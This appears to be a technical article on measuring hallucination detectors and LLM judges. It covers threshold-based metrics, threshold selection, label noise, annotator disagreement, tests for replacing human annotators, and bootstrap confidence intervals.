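AUROC and AUC-PR describe a whole ranking, but a deployed detector uses one threshold, and many LLM judges answer only yes or no. Fixed-threshold measures summarise the confusion table that these yes-or-no decisions produce. With "hallucinated" as the positive class, true positives (TP) are hallucinated texts that the evaluator flags, and false negatives (FN) are hallucinated texts that it misses. False positives (FP) are sound texts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are sound texts that it passes.

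- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Matthews coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
- Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, and for yes-or-no answers it equals AUROC with ties counted as half. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ignores true negatives. Macro F1 is the simple average of the two classes' F1 scores, while weighted F1 gives the larger class more weight. The Matthews coefficient is the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's r between two yes-or-no variables. Chance agreement in kappa is the agreement expected if the evaluator flagged the same number of texts at random.

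*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B finds 47 and raises 69 false alarms. The table adds two constant evaluators, and the figures for weighted F1, the Matthews coefficient and kappa are calculated from the same counts.

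| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Flags nothing | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.43 | 0.42 | undefined | undefined |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator that flags nothing has higher accuracy than both judges and a higher weighted F1 than Judge A. For an evaluator that flags everything or nothing, balanced accuracy and kappa don't change with prevalence, but the F1 for flagging everything rises with it. The Matthews coefficient is undefined in both cases, though software often returns 0.

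Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different language models misbehave. If the true rate is x, a judge measures

measured rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is called Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Judge A preserves 61% of the true difference and Judge B preserves 49%, assuming each judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models.

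The measured difference also has to stand out from random variation. Judge A flags 19.6% of responses and Judge B flags 11.6%, and a measured rate varies more from sample to sample the closer it is to 50%. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single verdict, 0.40 for A and 0.32 for B, gives 1.55 and 1.53, so the judges are almost equally good at detecting a small difference near this prevalence. The Matthews coefficient is this ratio multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels, so it is also nearly equal for the two judges.

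Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, using each measure to pick the best of three judges for ranking five models. Balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This is good evidence for balanced accuracy over the other three, but the simulation did not include the Matthews coefficient or kappa.

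One objection to kappa is that it measures consistency between two raters, while a judge should be evaluated on its accuracy against the truth. Kappa also falls when one class is rare. GPT-5-mini's verdicts on the Llama answers from Valjakka and colleagues have a balanced accuracy of 0.88, an F1 of 0.86 and a kappa of 0.76. At 5% prevalence with the same TPR and FPR, balanced accuracy stays at 0.88, but F1 drops to 0.47 and kappa to 0.43. One practical advantage of kappa is that researchers already use it to measure agreement between annotators, so they can compare a judge with a second human annotator on the same texts.

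### Setting the threshold on separate data

All these measures are too optimistic if researchers choose the threshold that works best on the test labels. Suppose an evaluator ranks four texts at random, two of them hallucinated. There are six equally likely arrangements. The best possible threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 1 in one of them, 0.75 in three and 0.50 in two, so the average is 0.71 even though the ranking is random. The bias shrinks as the test set grows, but it also favours evaluators with many distinct scores, because they offer more thresholds to try. Kulkarni and colleagues chose thresholds to maximise weighted F1, which carries this risk.

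One solution is to choose the threshold on other labelled texts, as *HalluScan* does for F1 with a validation split. Another is to fix it in advance. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a collection of fact-checking datasets called LLM-AggreFact, uses the midpoint of each evaluator's score range, usually 0.5, in order to find evaluators that work on new tasks without further tuning. Most of the evaluators gave scores near the extremes, so small changes to the threshold made little difference. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* still advises users to try tuning the threshold for their own data, but the best language models gain little from it.

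### What current benchmarks report

Benchmarks of detectors that return a continuous score mostly use AUROC. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compare 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with "hallucinated" as the positive class and labels from GPT-4o-mini. They use AUROC because earlier studies did and because it covers all thresholds. *HalluScan* also uses AUROC as its main measure. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) follows earlier work in using AUROC, but also reports accuracy and F1, and notes that class imbalance can bias accuracy.

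*PARALLAX* (2026) runs two checks on every AUROC above 0.85. It shuffles the test labels 30 times to check that the average AUROC falls to about 0.5, and it compares the detector with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. If the detector's AUROC and the baseline's differ by less than 0.05, it flags the result as a possible artefact of the dataset.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports AUC-PR alongside AUROC because the classes may be imbalanced, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the same reason in its general advice. This argument is weaker for question answering. The two lowest hallucination rates in the study by Valjakka and colleagues were 30.3% on TriviaQA and 30.6% on TruthfulQA.

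Fixed-threshold measures are more common for judges and fact-checkers that return a verdict. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) validated two automatic judgements of answers about images. For the share of essential facts that an answer covers, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with people's. Converting this share to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 gave a macro F1 of 72.3%. For contradictions, macro F1 was 78.2%, with "no contradiction" as the positive class. The paper also gives precision and recall for each class, which show that the judge was right 90.7% of the time when it found no contradiction but only 63.4% when it reported one.

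LLM-AggreFact ranks fact-checkers by balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets, and *MiniCheck* explains the choice by citing earlier studies. The average gives every dataset the same weight, even though one has 358 claims and another, RAGTruth, has 16,371. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system their company sells, which combines the verdicts of three commercial models. It averaged 79.51%, just above the 79.45% of the best system on the leaderboard in November 2026.

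*Verify with Caution* (2025) warns that checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite this warning and publish both error rates for every dataset. Their results on RAGTruth, where 7.8% of claims are unsupported, show how large the difference can be. Readers A and B are two of the three models in the system, each tested alone. Precision and F1 are calculated from the published error rates and class sizes, with "unsupported" as the positive class.

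| | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 90.8% | 15.1% | 87.84% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Reader A | 78.9% | 7.3% | 85.80% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Reader B | 83.3% | 7.5% | 87.90% | 0.48 | 0.61 |

GauntletScore and Reader B have nearly the same balanced accuracy. GauntletScore catches about 95 more unsupported claims but raises about 1,150 more false alarms. Someone who checks flags by hand would probably prefer Reader B, while someone who considers a missed error very serious might accept the extra work of using GauntletScore.

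## How far do annotator disagreement and small samples limit either measure?

Pearson's r and AUC-PR both measure agreement with human labels, which are sometimes wrong. If an annotator overlooks a wrong date and the evaluator flags it, the correct flag counts as a false alarm, while an evaluator that also misses it gets credit. Researchers usually have two people label some of the same texts to estimate how reliable the labels are.

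Two annotators labelled 201 of the 1,908 sentences in the biography dataset of Manakul and colleagues. Cohen's kappa was 0.595 for the three accuracy grades and 0.748 with the two inaccurate grades merged. If both annotators used the grades about as often as they occur in the whole dataset, they disagreed on about 27% of sentences with three grades and 10% with two. Most disagreements were therefore about whether an inaccuracy was major or minor, a distinction that the non-factual* test depends on.

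When the two annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label. This raises the share of sentences labeled inaccurate, because one annotator's vote is enough. For example, if each annotator alone would call 73% of sentences inaccurate and they disagree on 10%, about 78% end up labeled inaccurate. The chance level of AUC-PR equals this share, so it rises by the same five points. In this dataset the effect is only about half a point, because few sentences had two annotators.

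Counting a text as hallucinated if either annotator flags it does more damage when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 10% of texts are hallucinated and two annotators each independently mislabel 5% of texts. Each sound text then has a 9.75% chance of at least one wrong flag, so about 19% of all texts are labelled "hallucinated", and almost half of those are sound.

### What label errors cost

Suppose each label flips with probability e, regardless of the evaluator's score. A hallucinated text then has the label 1 with probability 1 − e, and a sound text has it with probability e. The difference between the two classes' average labels shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, and the covariance between scores and labels shrinks by the same factor. The flips also change the prevalence to π′ = e + (1 − 2e)π, and with it the standard deviation of the labels. The result is

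measured r = true r × (1 − 2e) × √(π(1 − π) / (π′(1 − π′)))

If 5% of labels are flipped and half the texts are hallucinated, the measured prevalence stays at 50% and r falls by 10%. If only a tenth of the texts are hallucinated, the same error rate raises the measured prevalence to 14%. This multiplies r by 0.9 × √(0.09 / 0.1204) ≈ 0.78, so r falls by 22%.

AUROC can be worked out by counting. Of 1,000 texts, 100 are hallucinated. The flips turn 5 of these into "sound" and 45 of the sound texts into "hallucinated", which leaves 140 texts labelled hallucinated (95 correctly) and 860 labelled sound (855 correctly). In a random pair with one text from each group, both labels are right 67.5% of the time. Both are wrong 0.2% of the time, and in the other 32.4% the two texts really belong to the same class, so the evaluator orders them by chance. If its true AUROC is 0.90, the measured value is

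0.675 × 0.90 + 0.002 × 0.10 + 0.324 × 0.50 = 0.77

The table shows what a study would measure with 5% of labels flipped.

| True value | Measured, 50% hallucinated | Measured, 10% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| r of 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| AUROC of 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| AUC-PR of 1 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

If 100 of 1,000 texts are hallucinated and annotators mislabel 5% of all texts, even a perfect ranking gets an AUC-PR of only 0.73, because 45 of the 140 texts labelled hallucinated are mislabelled sound texts, scattered among the other sound ones. A 5% error rate is realistic, because two annotators who err independently at this rate disagree on 9.5% of texts, about as often as the annotators of the biographies did.

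In practice, annotators' errors are rarely independent of the evaluator's. If the annotators and the evaluator miss the same 20 of 100 hallucinations and agree on everything else, the measured r is 1, although the evaluator's true recall is 0.80. Double annotation can't reveal this if both annotators miss the same hallucinations.

### When consistent annotators measure something else

High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee that they are judging the intended quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. On ratings of how consistent each summary was with its source article, the judge's Pearson correlation was 0.605 with the average rating from three experts and 0.025 with the average rating from five crowdworkers.

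The crowdworkers were not answering at random. Each one's consistency ratings had a correlation of about 0.63 with the average of the other four. Reliability, the expected correlation between two equally good sets of ratings, grows with the number of raters k:

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

One crowdworker's reliability was 0.496, so the average of five has a reliability of 0.83. The highest correlation an evaluator could be expected to reach with that average is the square root of 0.83, or 0.91. Researchers sometimes divide r by such a ceiling to correct for noisy labels, but here that would raise the judge's correlation only from 0.025 to 0.027. They also could not tell from the reliability figure that the two groups had judged different things.

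Narayanan did find a problem by calculating how much of the variation in ratings depended on which of the 16 systems wrote the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, across four qualities, but about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The crowd ratings varied with the article instead, so they were of little use for comparing systems.

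This doesn't prove that the experts were right, and they probably agreed more because they rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. But the experts' average had a correlation of 0.006 with the crowd's consistency ratings, no better than the judge's. We can therefore infer little about the judge's quality from its low correlation with the crowd.

### Is an evaluator as good as a person?

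A human baseline measures how well a person does at the evaluator's task, and it is usually well below 1. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. A fourth person of the same ability agrees with that vote on only 88% of texts. Each of the original three agrees with it on 91%, because their own label is part of the vote. For a fair comparison, researchers should leave an annotator's label out of the consensus used to judge that annotator.

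Some evaluators do better than the human baseline. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for Mu-SHROOM, a competition to find the hallucinated parts of language models' answers in 14 languages. The team also labelled the English validation set of 50 answers by hand. Its annotators' correlation with the official labels averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.48, while its best system reached 0.55.

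The system predicted the official labels better than these people did, but this doesn't show that it was better at recognising false statements. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) explain in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that the official annotators had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that their own annotators did worse because they lacked those exact pages and may have followed different guidelines. The system also had an advantage because the team had tuned its prompt to match the official labels. Such tuning can teach a system where the official annotators start and end a highlighted phrase, which has little to do with whether a statement is true.

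English was also an unusually hard language for this comparison. On the validation set, each official annotator marked on average 45% of the characters that any of them highlighted in English, compared with 85% in Italian. Part of the gap arises because more people annotated the English texts, and this share falls as annotators are added. The comparison doesn't show that the systems generally beat people, because a version that checked answers against a graph of facts had a correlation of only 0.24, lower than that of every human annotator on the team.

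### Disagreement can hide an evaluator's mistakes

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, examined the effect of separating clear cases from disputed ones. For MNLI, one of their natural language inference (NLI) datasets, five people labelled each pair of sentences, and Claude 3 Sonnet was the judge. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of annotators and corrects for chance.

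| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge does worse than people on items where people were unanimous, but it seems to match them over all items because the disputed items hide the difference.

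The comparison itself produces part of this pattern. Agreement among people is exactly 1 on the unanimous items because the researchers selected them for it, and a sixth person would sometimes disagree. On disputed items the judge has an advantage, because its labels are compared with a majority vote while people's labels are compared with one another. The judge's error rate on the unanimous items is more useful. The judge contradicted all five people on 11% of them, and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. Annotator error is unlikely to explain so many conflicts.

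Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by how much the annotators agreed. For hallucination, this would show whether an evaluator fails on obvious fabrications or only on claims that annotators also disagree about.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the human baseline into a formal test, the alt-test, which needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how closely the model and that person agree with the remaining annotators on each text. It then calculates the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance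 for the higher cost of human annotation, set at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Passing doesn't show that a model's labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, predicting the annotators' majority vote gives the best possible result, even where the majority is wrong.

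The basic version is also weak when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 5% of texts are hallucinated and three annotators each mislabel 5% of texts independently. A judge that calls every text sound misses every hallucination, but each annotator wrongly flags about as many sound texts. The judge and the annotator each do at least as well as the other on 95.7% of texts. With an allowance of 0.1, this useless judge would usually pass the test with 100 texts. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which hallucination studies should use.

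A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using chance-corrected agreement. It draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if repeating this on resampled texts clearly shows that the replacement adds no more than 10% to the annotators' disagreement. An alpha of 0.60, for example, may fall no lower than 0.56. The judge in the example above that calls everything sound would fail, because it would lower alpha from 0.45 to 0.20.

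The new test can be used when different people labeled different texts, as they did in 11 of the study's 20 datasets. Across 18 models, 35% of the model-dataset combinations passed with the default prompt and 47% with each model's best prompt. One image dataset had independent correct labels. There, 8 of the 9 model-prompt combinations at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

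About 100 texts were often enough, but yes-or-no labels require more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy label with another changes little.

Trying many models and prompts makes it more likely that at least one combination will pass. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the alt-test for 87.4% of the grading criteria, but only 41.9% of all combinations passed. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some could have passed by luck. Testing the chosen combination on new texts would show whether its result holds up.

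### Labels that keep the disagreement

Researchers can make disagreements part of the label instead of settling them. In SHROOM-Visions 2026, a competition to find hallucinations in texts about images, the label of each character is the share of annotators who marked it. With three annotators, the label can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Systems estimate the probability that each character is hallucinated. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main unlabelled score, which is Spearman's correlation between these shares and a system's probabilities, calculated for each text and then averaged.

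These labels are graded, so correlation can use them directly, while AUC-PR would require a cut-off. Suppose three annotators read a 100-character answer, and 10 characters have three marks, 20 have two, 30 have one and 40 have none. Prevalence is 60% if one mark is enough, 30% if a majority is required and 10% if all three must agree. Spearman's correlation uses all four levels and rewards a system for lower confidence where annotators disagreed. But the share of three annotators who marked a character is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show whether they disagreed because a claim was debatable or because one of them was careless.

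Like Pearson's r, Spearman's correlation is undefined when one of the lists is constant, as happens when the annotators or the system find no hallucination. The organisers then give a score of 1 if both lists are empty and 0 if only one is. A single mistaken mark on a text with no hallucinations can therefore lower a system's score from 1 to 0.

Under this rule, a baseline that never marks anything scores 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese, which are the shares of texts with no marked hallucinations. The best English system scored 0.554, but its average on texts with marked hallucinations could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.66, depending on how many of the unmarked texts it got right. Reporting scores on the unmarked texts separately would remove this ambiguity.

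### How uncertain is a single result?

Even with perfect labels, a small test set gives an imprecise result. For Pearson's r, a standard approximation converts r to a scale on which its error is close to normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(N − 3)

One evaluator in the multilingual study by Kang and colleagues had an r of 0.31 on 111 sentences. This gives a z of 0.32 with a standard error of 0.096, so the 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.51 for z and 0.13 to 0.47 for r. The data are therefore compatible with a correlation anywhere from very weak to moderate. Estimating an r of this size to within 0.10 takes about 320 independent texts, and to within 0.05 about 1,260.

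The uncertainty in AUC-PR depends especially on the number of positive texts. Its standard error is roughly √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the area and n is that number. The published baselines for those 111 sentences imply that only 12 to 19 were factual. With 12 positives, an AUC-PR of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.92.

A more flexible method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test set:

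1. Draw texts from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Calculate AUC-PR on the new sample.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Prevalence varies from sample to sample, and the chance level of AUC-PR varies with it. To estimate uncertainty at a fixed prevalence, researchers can resample the two classes separately. When a test set has only a handful of positives, resampling cannot make up for the kinds of hallucination missing from the set.

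Hallucinations cluster within passages, so eight sentences about one person carry less information than eight about different people. In the biography dataset, if half the variation in the labels lies between passages, the 1,908 sentences estimate prevalence only about as precisely as 420 independent ones. A bootstrap should therefore draw 238 whole passages with replacement and keep every sentence in each. Narayanan did the equivalent with SummEval by resampling its 100 articles instead of its 1,600 summaries. For consistency, the judge's correlations with experts and crowdworkers differed by 0.58, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.65.

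These intervals come from resampling texts with the labels held fixed, so they don't capture the variation that different annotators would add. When each text has several labels, researchers can resample the labels too, as Omar and colleagues do.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same texts

Two evaluators can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Another evaluator in the study by Kang and colleagues had an r of 0.49, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.62, which overlaps the interval for 0.31. If the two had scored separate sets of 111 sentences, the p-value for the difference would be 0.11. But they scored the same sentences, so an easy sample helps both. If their scores have a correlation of 0.55, as they did in English, a test that accounts for the shared sentences gives a p-value of about 0.03.

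For AUC-PR, the paired bootstrap scores both evaluators on each resampled test set and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, there is evidence that one evaluator is better. For yes-or-no judges, the comparison needs only the texts that exactly one of them labelled correctly. Suppose one judge labels nine more texts correctly than another out of 300. If only the first judge was right on 12 texts and only the second was right on 3, the p-value is 0.04. If the counts are 36 and 27, it is 0.31, although the difference in accuracy is the same.

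Vázquez and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the whole SHROOM-Visions leaderboard, with 25,000 resamples. They ranked systems by a stricter correlation that also requires the right type of hallucination. The top English system scored 0.433, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.57, and its rank ranged from 1st to 10th. The second-ranked system beat it in 45% of the resamples. They conclude that small differences on the leaderboard are not evidence that one system is better.

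That advice is sound, but the published intervals look too wide. The baseline that marks nothing scores 1 on 15.5% of the English texts and 0 on the rest. With about 1,200 texts, ordinary resampling would give an interval of roughly 0.135 to 0.175. The published interval is 0.03 to 0.30, as wide as one would expect from fewer than 30 independent texts. The baseline gets the same ones and zeros on the competition's overlap score, yet the published interval for that score is 0.07 to 0.25. The ranking may therefore be more stable than the organisers' analysis suggests.
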